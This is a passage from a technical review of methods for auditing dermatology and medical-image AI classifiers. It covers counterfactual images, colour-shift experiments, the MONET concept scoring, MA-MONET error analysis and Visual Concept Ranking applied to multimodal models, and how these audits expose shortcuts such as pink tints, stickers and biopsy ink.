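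| Hair on surrounding skin | Debatable | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones |
| Net-like pattern on surrounding skin | Debatable | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| Pink tint | Undesirable | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma |

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for both image types, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had never trained on. Blue-white veils also appeared for some classifiers, most prominently SIIM-ISIC, usually in the malignant copy. These results are reassuring because all five classifiers responded to lesion changes that dermatologists also look for.

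A feature that dermatologists endorse can still lead to a wrong prediction. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as melanoma partly because of its dark pigment and atypical network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it for the same reasons. ModelDerm missed a melanoma that it would have caught if the pigment had been lighter, which is the opposite of how a dermatologist would use pigment. An audit therefore has to record both the feature and the direction of its effect.

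A classifier might reasonably use brown spots because they can indicate sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma. DeGrave also cites evidence that skin around melanomas shows sun damage more often than skin around harmless moles. If later research confirms this, dermatologists might come to endorse the feature. Even then, a classifier that lowers its melanoma score when there are more spots would be using them wrongly, and the audit found effects in both directions.

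Hair may help a classifier because it indicates where on the body a lesion is. The classifier could also have learned a coincidence in its training data. In *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Daneshjou suggests that a training set might contain many melanomas that happened to be on hairy skin. In the dermoscopic images, hair usually lowered the score, so a coincidence there would mean that hairy skin appeared mostly with harmless lesions. The audit did not trace either effect to the training images.

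Whether a feature is debatable or undesirable is also a matter of judgement. The published article's abstract lists the texture of the surrounding skin as undesirable, but in the thesis DeGrave notes that skin grooves may provide clues to a lesion's location, the patient's age or past sun exposure. The texture can still cause errors, as when Scanoma gave another harmless lesion a malignant score partly because the surrounding skin lacked a prominent net-like pattern.

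The researchers also measured how often each dermatologist agreed with the classifier about which copy looked more malignant. Agreement was generally above chance, but it was below chance (negative kappa) for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on both image types, although other classifiers were more accurate. Agreement measures whether the changes that raise a classifier's score look malignant to a dermatologist, not whether the classifier diagnoses real lesions correctly.

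### Changing only the colour

A counterfactual image usually differs from the original in several ways, so the researchers wanted to alter one feature alone and measure the effect. They had no reliable way to add an atypical pigment network to a lesion without changing anything else. Colour was easier to isolate because they could calculate the change exactly.

They converted all 20,260 dermoscopic images to a format that describes each pixel by its lightness, $L^*$, and two colour coordinates, $u^*$ and $v^*$. They then added the same offset to the colour coordinates of every pixel, left $L^*$ unchanged, and converted the images back. They varied the direction of the offset to produce tints of every hue, but kept its size at 20 units, which they chose by eye to make the tints visible but plausible.

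The results matched the dermatologists' descriptions. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma scored them as more malignant. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. A drop of that size would move a lesion from 0.60 to 0.43 and, with a cut-off of 0.5, change the prediction from malignant to benign. Repeating the experiment with two other ways of shifting colour led to similar conclusions.

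This is the study's strongest evidence that the classifiers use an undesirable feature, because each lesion kept its shape and texture. It also supports the researchers' view that "pinker skin" in the counterfactuals came from lighting or colour balance rather than inflammation. Digital cameras make similar adjustments when they correct for the colour of the light, so a different camera setting could change the score for the same lesion. Partly for this reason, the researchers advised regulators to check that test images resemble those a device will receive in use.

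The opposite effects in DeepDerm and Scanoma also make a general correction difficult. Pinkish light would raise one classifier's scores, which could cause more false alarms, and lower the other's. A clinic would therefore have to test its own classifier with its own cameras.

### Darker skin or dimmer light

In the clinical photographs, the second most common difference was in the skin around the lesion, which was consistently darker in the malignant copy. Sometimes the skin darkened only at the lesion's edge, which in effect enlarged the lesion, and sometimes it darkened only in a shadowed area. In other pairs, the skin darkened evenly. The difference was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC.

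An even darkening could mean that the classifier gives higher melanoma scores to people with dark skin or to dim photographs. The two are hard to separate because a pixel's brightness depends on both how much light reaches the skin and what share of it the skin reflects. Skin that reflects 60% of the light from a 50-unit lamp looks as bright as skin that reflects 30% from a 100-unit lamp, since both return 30 units. A generator that darkens the pixels could be simulating darker skin or dimmer light, and the dermatologists would see the same result.

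The researchers tried to settle the question by changing the brightness of the clinical photographs in three ways. They multiplied the light intensities, added a constant to the perceived lightness, and multiplied the lightness in a newer colour system. The conclusions varied considerably with the method, unlike in the colour experiment. The largest average change in any classifier's score ranged from 0.06 to 0.21. Even a consistent result would not have identified skin tone as the cause, because all three methods change the brightness of the whole photograph.

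Either explanation could disadvantage patients with dark skin. A classifier that responds directly to skin tone might raise more false alarms for them. One that responds only to lighting could still be less accurate for them, because manufacturers have often designed cameras to expose light skin correctly. The researchers note that reflections, which also appeared in some of the counterfactuals, could bias predictions for dark skin photographed with a flash.

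The researchers became more cautious about this finding when they revised the paper. In the preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, they wrote that the study revealed how bias against dark skin may arise, and stressed that SIIM-ISIC had been trained only on images of light skin. In the revised text, they describe several possible causes of unequal performance and call the precise explanation unclear. The later wording fits the evidence better, because the audit shows that darker skin around the lesion is associated with higher scores but does not measure error rates for patients with different skin tones.

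*Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* (2026) proposes a more precise way to edit skin colour. It treats the colour in a photograph as a mixture of skin tone, illumination and camera settings, which a single number for skin tone cannot describe. A model learns to represent and alter this mixture from unlabelled skin images, and another step prevents unintended colour changes in local details such as scars and ink marks. An auditor could repeat the brightness experiment with such edits, but would first have to check that an edit meant to change skin tone does not also change the lighting, for example by photographing the same patients under several lamps.

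### Frequency, effect size and missed features

How often the dermatologists noted a feature does not measure how strongly it affects a classifier, because the frequency also depends on how many pictures the feature is relevant to, how readily the generator changes it, and how easily a person can see the change. A faint tint might change a score substantially and still go unnoticed. The dermatologists noted a change in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs, but DeepDerm had the largest average response to the colour shifts.

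The two readers usually agreed on whether a feature had an effect and in which direction, but they often disagreed about how frequently it appeared. Specialists with other training might have noticed different features. Another team could have grouped the free-text descriptions differently, for instance by counting redness and visible small vessels as one feature. Small differences in frequency between classifiers therefore mean little.

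Generators of this kind struggle to make large changes of shape, so the counterfactuals may understate the importance of a lesion's size. Diameter, one of the ABCDE signs, did not feature prominently in the results, but this is weak evidence that the classifiers ignore it. The method also does not show how features interact. For example, redness might raise a score only in a dark lesion, and a count of separate differences would not reveal this.

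Rare features are equally hard to assess. A random sample of 100 ISIC 2019 images would include only two or three with ink marks, so the audit provides little evidence about how these classifiers respond to ink. An auditor who suspected that ink affects a classifier would do better to add it directly, as in the gentian violet experiment.

Colour and brightness were the only features the researchers tested by changing the original images directly, and only the colour results were consistent. The evidence for pigment networks, brown spots and hair comes from the counterfactuals alone. This evidence is stronger than a simple correlation, because the generator learned to make changes that changed the classifier's score. But if the generator tended to darken a lesion whenever it added a pigment network, the readers would have recorded both changes, even if only the darkening affected the score.

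Some patterns may also have no name. Neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, a task that ophthalmologists find difficult, and researchers have only partly explained how. If a melanoma classifier used a pattern like that, dermatologists might see the difference between a pair of counterfactuals but be unable to describe it.

### Measuring what the descriptions leave out

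Members of the same group later tried to measure how much of a classifier's performance is explained by features that people can name. In *DREAM*, Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict a patient's race from chest radiographs (AUROC about 0.96) and sex from dermoscopic images (about 0.78). Doctors find both tasks difficult, so the tasks are well suited to finding patterns that people tend to miss.

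The researchers used several methods to find clues to sex in the skin images. In one, they grouped similar-looking images, then compared the group with the most predicted men to the group with the most predicted women. Hair was much more common in the group with more predicted men. They then balanced the training images so that hair no longer indicated sex, trained a new classifier and repeated the search, which identified stickers on the skin as another possible clue. They also generated pairs of "male" and "female" counterfactual images.

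To measure the contribution of these clues, they used a technique they call removal via balancing. It leaves the pictures unchanged and gives some test images more weight than others, so that a clue such as hair is no longer related to sex in the weighted test set. If $A$ is the original AUROC and $A_b$ is the AUROC after balancing, the share of performance that the clue explains is

$$\frac{A - A_b}{A - 0.5}$$

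The identified clues explained about 42% of the gap between the original AUROC and chance for sex, and 15% for race. This corresponds to a fall in AUROC from 0.78 to about 0.66 for sex and from 0.96 to about 0.89 for race, so the race classifier would remain very accurate without those clues.

The remaining 58% and 85% could come from patterns that only a machine can detect, or from ordinary features that nobody has thought to test. The 42% is also an uncertain measure of what the classifier uses, because balancing one clue partly balances anything that accompanies it. If hair tends to appear with older age, for example, some of the effect attributed to hair may be due to age. The researchers caution that the technique does not establish what causes the predictions.

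These results suggest another reason to be wary of hair as a feature in melanoma classifiers. A classifier could infer a patient's sex from hair, then use sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Gadgil and colleagues showed that the second step can hurt performance. They selected training images in which sex was related to melanoma, and external test images in which the relationship was reversed. They varied the odds ratio, defined as the odds of melanoma in images of women divided by the odds in images of men. With a ratio of 0.5 in training and 2 in testing, the AUROC on external images was 6% lower than when sex and melanoma were unrelated. When sex predicted melanoma perfectly in training, performance fell sharply.

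Performance on images from the same sources as the training set stayed high and improved as the relationship became stronger. The relationship also reverses without researchers selecting the images. Across the sources in the ISIC archive, the odds ratio ranged from 0.475 to 1.185, so melanoma was more common in images of men at some sites and in images of women at others.

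## Skin images from Vienna and Barcelona: criteria scored automatically

Labelling images with diagnostic criteria takes experts so long that few collections have such labels. SkinCon has them for only 3,886 images, while the ISIC archive holds more than 70,000 dermoscopic images, most with little more than a diagnosis. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) adds that collections use different sets of labels, so auditors cannot simply pool them.

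Chanwoo Kim, Soham Gadgil and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the audit of five melanoma classifiers, tried to remove the need for expert labels with MONET (Medical Concept Retriever), introduced in *Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model grounded in medical literature* (2024). MONET is a vision-language model, which places images and text in one space so that an auditor can score any image against any phrase. In *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, their account of the project, the researchers explain that they built MONET to inspect other models, not to make diagnoses.

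### Scoring an image against a phrase

The researchers gathered 105,550 skin images with accompanying text, about half from medical articles and half from 55 textbooks. They used this collection to further train CLIP, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images from the web.

One network turns an image into 768 numbers, and another does the same for a text. Contrastive training adjusts both networks so that an image's numbers move closer to those of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. If captions that mention ulcers accompany pictures of ulcers often enough, the word and the pictures get similar numbers, so nobody has to label ulcers.

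To score an image for erythema (redness of the skin), MONET compares it with a sentence such as "This is skin image of erythema" and with the same sentence without the last word. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If $s_c$ is the similarity to the sentence with the concept and $s_r$ the similarity to the one without it, the concept score is

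$$p = \frac{e^{s_c/\lambda}}{e^{s_c/\lambda} + e^{s_r/\lambda}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the score. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an image with similarities of 0.26 and 0.24 scores 0.88, and one with 0.23 and 0.24 scores 0.27. The score is safer for ranking images than for deciding whether one image shows erythema, because a score of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of such images show it.

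### Agreement with dermatologists' labels

Two dermatologists confirmed that the images with the highest erythema scores did show redness. That check says little about the red images that MONET ranked low. The researchers therefore also compared the scores with SkinCon's expert labels on 1,645 clinical photographs, using the 21 concepts that had at least 30 positive examples. The preprint of their paper gives these results:

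| Model | Mean AUROC | Concepts with AUROC above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| MONET | 0.766 | 19 of 21 |
| CLIP, without the skin images | 0.692 | 9 of 21 |
| Network trained on SkinCon labels | 0.692 | 11 of 21 |

The preprint concludes that MONET outperforms supervised models, which are trained on expert labels. The researchers later softened this claim. In the code repository, suinleelab describes MONET as competitive with such models, and *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, calls it comparable to supervised models built on small datasets. The softer wording is fairer because the supervised network had only about 1,050 training images after the researchers set some aside for testing and tuning, and it might well have overtaken MONET with more.

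An AUROC of 0.766 also means that an image without the concept scores higher than one with it in nearly a quarter of such pairs. Errors this frequent are a serious problem for a clinician who wants to know whether one lesion is ulcerated, but less of a problem for an auditor comparing thousands of malignant images with thousands of benign ones, provided the errors are equally common in both groups.

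A mean score can also hide a model's failure to recognise particular concepts. *Data Alignment for Zero-Shot Concept Generation in Dermatology AI* (2024) reports separate results for each concept across five versions of an image-text model. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.89 for ulcers, but from 0.42 to 0.52, or roughly chance, for scale (flaking skin), although 686 images showed it.

Another team retested MONET when introducing a rival model. *Derm1M* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.689 for MONET on the seven-point checklist, and its averages imply about 0.75 on 32 SkinCon concepts. The checklist result is more worrying for melanoma audits. The team also examined the ten ISIC images that each model scored highest for various artifacts. MONET made mistakes with faint rulers and fingernails, though ten images per artifact is a very small test.

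The MONET researchers found similar accuracy on light, intermediate and dark skin, but they measured it against SkinCon's labels, which may be less reliable on dark skin. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared SkinCon's labels on light and dark skin within the same disease, after removing near-duplicate photographs. The odds that annotators had marked erythema were 0.17 times as high on dark skin. For example, if they marked it in 60% of light-skinned patients with a disease, they would have marked it in about 20% of dark-skinned patients with the same disease.

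Redness is harder to see on dark skin, where it often looks violet or dusky, so missed signs are the most plausible explanation. Li and colleagues checked the labels against other dermatologists' captions but could not confirm this, because only 109 images were usable and those dermatologists had seen the same photographs. The patients could also have differed in disease stage or treatment.

A network that Li and colleagues trained on the SkinCon labels reproduced the pattern on new images (odds ratio 0.25), even though they never gave it the skin type. They then tried three standard methods for finding wrong labels, and all three were worse at finding possible missed erythema (AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.65) than a formula based only on how common erythema is in each disease (0.72). Li and colleagues did not test MONET, which was trained on captions, not on SkinCon. But if MONET also missed redness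 on dark skin, scoring it against SkinCon's labels would count many of those misses as correct.

### What separates malignant from benign images

To audit a dataset, the researchers average the positions of its malignant images in MONET's space, do the same for the benign images, and subtract the benign average from the malignant one. This gives a direction from benign to malignant, and its dot product with a phrase's position shows which group the phrase fits better.

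Suppose the space had two dimensions, with the malignant average at (0.6, 0.5) and the benign average at (0.4, 0.6). The direction from benign to malignant is (0.2, −0.1). A phrase at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10, so it fits the malignant images better, while a phrase at (0, 1) scores −0.10. The auditor needs no cut-off for deciding which images contain the concept, but a feature present in 1% of the images barely moves the average, even if a model relies on it heavily in those images.

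The researchers applied this method to 10,091 malignant and 61,151 benign images from ISIC, using SkinCon's 48 concepts and eight more terms for colours and artifacts. "Ulcer", "erosion", "warty", "pinkish" and "blue" were most strongly associated with the malignant images. "Ulcer" and "erosion" make medical sense because open sores are common in skin cancers.

The concept "orange sticker" had the strongest association with benign images. Dermatologists use the stickers to mark lesions, and Chanwoo Kim told the Allen School that they often appear on children, whose lesions tend to be benign. A classifier trained on these images could learn to treat a sticker as a sign of a harmless lesion and miss a melanoma in an adult when there is a sticker beside it.

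Other results suggest that the method is sensitive to wording. "Pinkish" was associated with malignant images, but "salmon", a very similar colour, was associated with benign ones. "Hypopigmentation" and "hyperpigmentation" are opposites, yet both were associated with benign images. Both associations could be correct for different lesions, but MONET may also be responding to pigment in general more than to whether there is too little or too much of it. Auditors could check a result by trying several phrases for the same property and looking at the top-scoring images for each.

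### Redness in two hospitals

ISIC combines images from many institutions, so the researchers repeated the audit separately for the two largest sources, the Medical University of Vienna (9,873 images) and the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona (12,302 images). Redness differed more between the two sources than any other concept did, and was associated with malignancy in Barcelona but with benign lesions in Vienna.

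The researchers illustrate this with the 1,000 reddest images from each hospital, most of which were malignant in Barcelona and benign in Vienna. This evidence is weaker than it seems because only 18% of the Vienna images are malignant, compared with about half of the Barcelona images, so a random 1,000 from Vienna would also be mostly benign. The comparison of averages is more convincing because it does not depend on how many malignant images each hospital contributed.

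The audit does not explain the reversal. One hospital might photograph more inflamed but harmless lesions, or its camera might give some images a red cast. Either way, a rule about redness that a model learned in one city would be backwards in the other. A similar difference between training collections could explain why the melanoma classifiers DeepDerm and Scanoma responded to a pink tint in opposite ways.

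### Finding the concepts behind a model's errors

Data with a misleading pattern will not necessarily produce a model that uses it. The researchers therefore developed a second audit, MA-MONET, which starts from a model's mistakes:

1. Group the test images by visual similarity, using a general-purpose image network.
2. Find the groups in which the audited model's accuracy is below its overall accuracy.
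3. Pair each of these with the most similar group in which accuracy is above the overall figure.
4. Use MONET to rank the concepts that are more strongly present in the group with more errors.

Comparing similar groups is meant to remove irrelevant differences. If two groups both show brown moles on pale skin and the model fails only on the group with more hair, the hair is a possible explanation.

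To test MA-MONET, the researchers trained classifiers on photographs in which every malignant lesion had a certain concept, such as crust, and no benign lesion did. They reversed this pattern in the test images. The average AUROC fell from 0.779 on images like those in training to 0.458 on the reversed set, slightly worse than guessing, so the classifiers had learned to rely on the concept. In 100 runs with five different concepts, MA-MONET ranked a correct concept first in 59% and among the top three in 89%. With CLIP in place of MONET, the figures were 27% and 66%.

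The test was generous because a run counted as a success if the list for any low-accuracy group contained a correct answer, and each run had about 20 such groups. Runs also had two correct answers on average, because planting one concept often brought another with it. If 20 lists were independent random orderings of SkinCon's 48 concepts, a correct answer would come first in at least one list in about 57% of runs, and would appear in the top three of at least one list in about 93%. This is not a proper baseline, because real lists resemble one another, which lowers the odds of a lucky hit. Still, success rates of 59% and 89% are weak evidence on their own. MONET's lead over CLIP is better evidence, since both worked with the same groups of images.

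The researchers then trained a classifier on each hospital's images and tested it on the other's. The preprint gives these AUROCs:

| Training images | Tested at the same hospital | Tested at the other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 0.885 | 0.707 |
| Barcelona | 0.844 | 0.741 |

MA-MONET linked several high-error groups to redness. In one of these groups, the Vienna-trained model classified 55 of 74 malignant lesions as benign. The Barcelona-trained model classified 103 of 197 benign lesions as malignant in its worst group, where the leading concepts included "pinkish", "erythema" and "red". Both results are as expected from the dataset audit.

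The direction of the errors may instead reflect how common malignancy was in the training data. A model trained where 18% of lesions are malignant will tend to give lower scores than one trained where half are, so the Vienna model might miss cancers in Barcelona whatever their colour. That would not explain the fall in AUROC, which depends only on how the scores are ranked. Redness cannot fully explain the Vienna model's poor performance either, because the group on which it did worst was characterised by "blue", "black" and "gray".

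A concept can accompany errors without causing them. The natural next step would have been to alter the redness of the images and see whether the predictions changed, as DeGrave and colleagues did with pink tints. MA-MONET is better seen as a way to decide which experiments to run. The published paper also includes a case study of a clinical trial of an AI system, and the concepts linked with errors there may not have caused them either.

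### Bottleneck models without expert labels

MONET's scores can also replace expert labels in a concept bottleneck model. The researchers used 11 concepts that dermatologists chose, largely from the ABCDE signs, and scored each against phrases with the opposite meaning. A simple weighted formula then turned the scores into a prediction.

The main benefit of scoring concepts automatically with MONET was that more images could be used for training. For predicting malignancy, 3,968 training photographs were available, but only 1,316 had SkinCon labels. With all 48 SkinCon concepts, the model built on MONET scores outperformed one built on the experts' labels. With the 11 chosen concepts, the MONET-based model had a mean AUROC of 0.805 for malignancy and 0.892 for melanoma. It beat an ordinary supervised network and the other alternatives in 15 of 20 random splits of the data for malignancy and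 18 of 20 for melanoma.

Cutting the concepts from 48 to 11 barely reduced performance for melanoma (0.896 to 0.892) but reduced it much more for malignancy in general (0.854 to 0.805). This is unsurprising because the short list was designed around melanoma, and many other skin cancers look quite different.

Most of the weights were positive or negative as a dermatologist would expect. Concepts matching the ABCDE criteria raised the melanoma score, and "regular" lowered it. This is reassuring about the formula, but it doesn't show that the concept scores measure what they are named for. As in other bottleneck models, a score for "asymmetry" could reflect something else, in this case anything that tends to appear in textbook pictures whose captions mention asymmetry. The scores are also soft concepts, like those that leaked information in the knee models. They are awkward to correct by hand,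 because a clinician who sees that a lesion is symmetrical has no obvious number to enter.

*A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (2024) replaces the weighted formula with a language model that diagnoses the lesion from the predicted concepts. MONET and ExpLICD, another model adapted to dermoscopic images, led to the most accurate diagnoses. General models such as CLIP often led to a diagnosis of an ordinary mole, whatever the lesion.

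The public dataset for ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark*, a diagnosis competition with 5,240 training lesions, now includes MONET's scores for seven groups of concepts with every image. Four groups describe the skin, such as ulceration and blood vessels, and three describe hair, gel and pen marks. Developers can use the last three to check for shortcuts without labelling anything. But the competition offers the scores as input data, so a classifier could learn directly from the pen-mark score.

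### Larger models and their labels

The rival model in *Derm1M*, DermLIP, learned from about a million image-text pairs covering 403,563 images, from sources ranging from YouTube videos to medical forums. Although it trained on nearly four times as many images as MONET, its average AUROC for concepts was only slightly higher, at 0.731 against 0.720, and the two were level on the seven-point checklist. DermLIP's smaller image network may have held it back, and so may the quality of its text. Wermelinger and colleagues found that 378,678 of the collection's 423,016 captions were exact copies of at least one other, and one caption appeared 2,945 times.

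Wermelinger and colleagues took labels from text instead of images. They had a language model read the captions and dialogues accompanying two collections and record which of the 48 SkinCon concepts they mentioned, then added two collections that already had expert labels. The resulting dataset, SkinLex, has 20,411 records, five times as many as SkinCon. Because a human has usually described the image already, the language model does not have to recognise anything in it. The method's weakness is that it records a concept as absent when the text does not mention it. The writer of a caption may have seen scale, for example, but left it out because it seemed unremarkable.

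ConceptCLIP extends automatic scoring beyond skin. Nie, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training*, trained it on 23 million captioned images from scientific articles, with the medical terms in each caption linked to a standard vocabulary. Like MONET, it learns to match whole images with whole captions. In a second stage of training, it also divides each image into small regions and finds the one that best matches each term, so it learns to associate "pleural effusion" with the part of the radiograph where the fluid is, without anyone outlining the fluid first.

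ConceptCLIP identified concepts 10.9% better than PMC-CLIP and 10.4% better than BiomedCLIP, two earlier biomedical models, on five datasets covering skin, blood cells, breast ultrasound and chest CT. These are relative gains, so a rise from 0.60 to about 0.665 would count as 10.9%. Matching regions as well as whole images helped on every dataset. SmartX Lab, the group behind the model, warns that the model may sometimes select an artifact or image noise as the best-matching region. If so, a high score for a sign of disease could come from a shortcut.

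Nie and colleagues also used ConceptCLIP to audit datasets. They counted how often it detected each concept in two classes of images and took the difference. In a tuberculosis collection, cavities and solid patches in the lung were more common in patients with the disease, and clear lung fields were more common in healthy people. For pneumonia, adding images from other hospitals brought the leading concepts closer to those radiologists had given. These results agree with medical knowledge, but GPT-4 wrote the lists of concepts to test, and the reported findings are all clinical signs. An audit for shortcuts would also need to test phrases such as "chest drain" or "text marker".

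In the version published in 2026, eight clinicians tested whether the model's explanations were useful. Each looked at an image and the model's prediction, gave a judgement, then saw a heat map for the relevant concepts and judged again. According to SmartX Lab, their accuracy in identifying findings rose from 68.1% to 76.2% over 252 assessments. After seeing the map, radiologists trusted correct predictions more and incorrect ones less. Some of the gain could come from looking twice, because no clinician reassessed a case without the map. The study covered pathology, ultrasound and radiology, so it offers no evidence about skin.

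How closely automatic labels match human ones depends heavily on the subject. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared the two on non-medical images. For bird features, the best model exceeded 90% in both precision (the share of its labels that were right) and recall (the share of true labels it found). For simple coloured shapes, the best model barely passed 30% on either measure. Simple images can therefore still get poor labels, and the researchers suspect that label quality depends on whether the model's training data included similar descriptions.

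*Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.910 for dermoscopic criteria on Derm7pt, compared with the 0.689 reported for MONET. The two tests may have used different images and scoring rules, but a gap that large suggests that these criteria can be scored more accurately than MONET scores them.

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) combine expert and automatic labels. Experts annotate a small sample, and a statistical model extends their labels to other images based on how close the images are in a vision-language model's space. The resulting concepts were more accurate than purely automatic ones even when experts had annotated only 1% of the data. For a collection the size of ISIC, that would be roughly 700 images, which a few dermatologists could manage. But if they overlooked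 erythema on dark skin in those images, the method could repeat the omission across the other 70,000.

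## Multimodal language models asked about skin lesions

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and produces text. A doctor can show it a photograph of a lesion and ask whether the lesion is malignant, without training a classifier for the task. The doctor can also put example cases in the prompt, each with a photograph and its diagnosis, a method called in-context learning. The examples change the model's answers but not its weights, so the results of an audit done with one prompt may not hold for another.

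Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) found in *BiasICL* that adding examples can improve a model's performance for one group of patients and worsen it for another. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify DDI photographs of light skin (Fitzpatrick types I and II) and dark skin (types V and VI). As they added examples, the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, rose for dark skin and fell for light skin. This happened whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or equal numbers of both. The result is puzzling because one would expect examples of light skin to help with light skin.

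The researchers kept the share of malignant examples the same as in the test images, because models also reproduce the rates in a prompt. When malignancy was more common in one skin group's examples, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted it more often for that group, with differences of up to about 30 percentage points. But even with equal rates, examples made GPT-4o predict malignancy about 10 points more often for dark skin than for light skin, compared with little difference without examples.

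The test set had only 104 images, with 13 malignant lesions in each skin group, so a single lesion changes a group's sensitivity by almost 8 percentage points. Xu and colleagues could not explain the result and suggested studying models whose weights are public.

### Ranking thousands of words

Several members of the same team then developed Visual Concept Ranking (VCR) to find out which visual features such a model uses. With TCAV, an auditor has to choose each concept and collect example images of it. VCR instead tests a long list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English plus a list of dermatological terms. As Janizek and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

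1. A vision-language model, OpenCLIP, scores every image against every word by cosine similarity, much as MONET does. Nobody has to label the images.
2. The auditor gives the audited model the same images, each with the full prompt, and records the activations at one layer just before the answer. For each word, a regression finds the weights $w$ that best predict the word's scores $y$ from the activations $A$, by minimising $\|Aw - y\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$. The second term keeps the weights small, which matters because there are thousands of activations and only a few hundred images. Scaled to length 1, the weights form the word's CAV, $v$.
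3. The auditor calculates how fast the log-probability of the answer "malignant", $S$, changes as the activations $a_i$ for each image move along the CAV. The word's importance is the average over all $N$ images:
$$\psi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla S(a_i) \cdot v$$
4. The auditor repeats the process on random resamples of the images and tests whether the word's average importance differs from zero. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 1,000 of 20,000 irrelevant words would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of words, so a word must reach 0.0000025.

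VCR averages the derivatives, so it keeps the information about their size that a TCAV score discards. It also needs little compute. Ranking the words for one layer took 60 to 90 seconds on a single graphics card, and going from 500 words to 20,000 added only 8 seconds.

A significant result means that a word's effect has a stable direction across the resamples, but with enough resamples even a tiny effect could be significant. VCR also shares TCAV's limitation of measuring the effect on only one class.

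### Association and reliance

MA-MONET, the audit described in the previous section, looks for concepts that accompany a model's errors. Janizek and colleagues object that this kind of audit can mistake a concept that only accompanies the errors for one the model relies on, and they give the example of a marker in the corner of a chest radiograph.

Suppose a hospital has 100 radiographs, 50 of them with pneumonia, and a marker appears on 45 of the pneumonia images and 5 of the others. A model that uses only the lungs and is always right will report pneumonia in 90% of the images with the marker and 10% of those without it. A correlational audit would therefore rank the marker as highly important, although painting over it would not change any of the model's answers. The auditor may be unable to foresee this, because developers often publish a model's weights but not its training data.

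To compare the two approaches, the researchers needed models in which they could measure reliance on a feature. They made images of simple shapes with eight pairs of features, such as red or green and square or circle. They then trained OpenFlamingo-4B, an open multimodal model with about 4 billion parameters, to complete the phrase "This image is" with "positive" or "negative". They varied how closely each feature matched the label and measured how much the feature's presence changed the probability of "positive" on a balanced set of images.

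VCR's scores correlated with these measured effects at 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs. The method failed for the other two, left or right and top or bottom. An auditor who suspects that a model uses an object's position would do better with a saliency map. For two of the successful pairs, the researchers' intended words were not significant, so they substituted words that had ranked highly, such as "loops" for hollow shapes. This makes the correlations for those pairs higher than an auditor could expect in practice.

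In this first test, VCR did slightly worse than a method that only correlated OpenCLIP's scores for a word with the model's answers, without using the model's internals. The correlation method worked well because the images in the audit resembled those in training.

They then made one feature correlate differently with the label in the training and auditing images. A reliable feature always accompanied a positive label. A second, misleading feature appeared in 10% of the positive training images and 90% of the negative ones, so a model should learn to treat it as evidence against a positive label. In the auditing dataset, it appeared in 80% of the positive images and 20% of the negative ones. Across 60 trained models, VCR correctly identified the direction of the misleading feature's influence 92% of the time, compared with 18% for the correlational score. Both methods were right about the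 reliable feature at least 98% of the time.

This is good evidence for the objection, but the size of the gap depends on the design. The researchers reversed the misleading feature to expose the weakness of a correlational method. Their correlational score also omitted MA-MONET's comparison of visually similar groups of images, so 18% is not MA-MONET's own success rate. And because the reliable feature predicted the label perfectly, some models may have barely used the misleading one. The 92% is the rate of agreement with the direction the training data should have produced.

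Associations in the auditing dataset can still affect VCR, because the regression that produces each CAV uses that dataset. In the hospital example, the activations that encode lung opacities would also help to predict the marker, so the CAV for "marker" could point partly towards opacities and raise the pneumonia score for that reason. VCR usually worked in the synthetic audit, where the misleading feature had a correlation of about 0.6 with the label. If every pneumonia image had the marker and no other image did, the regression would have little information to separate the marker from the opacities.

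### Ink on light and dark skin

VCR needs the model's gradients, which companies do not provide for commercial models such as GPT-4o. Janizek and colleagues therefore looked for an open model with the same odd behaviour and found OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, whose performance improved for dark skin and worsened for light skin as they added examples to the prompt. They ran VCR on DDI images for each skin group, with and without examples.

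The concepts "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (bleeding under the skin that shows as purple patches or pinpoint dots) were among those that raised the probability of "malignant". At least one was significant in every setting except light skin with examples. But the images that scored highest for both concepts mostly showed blue or purple biopsy ink.

Someone who read only the names might have concluded that the model was using a clinical sign. Recognising the shortcut required a person who knew what biopsy ink looks like. The method chooses names by their OpenCLIP scores, which doesn't guarantee that the best-scoring word describes what the images share.

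The ranking suggested that adding ink would raise the "malignant" score for dark skin in both settings, but for light skin only in the setting without examples. To test this, the researchers used Gemini 3 to generate close-up pictures of light and dark skin, then added four purple dots at random places. The model's scores changed as predicted.

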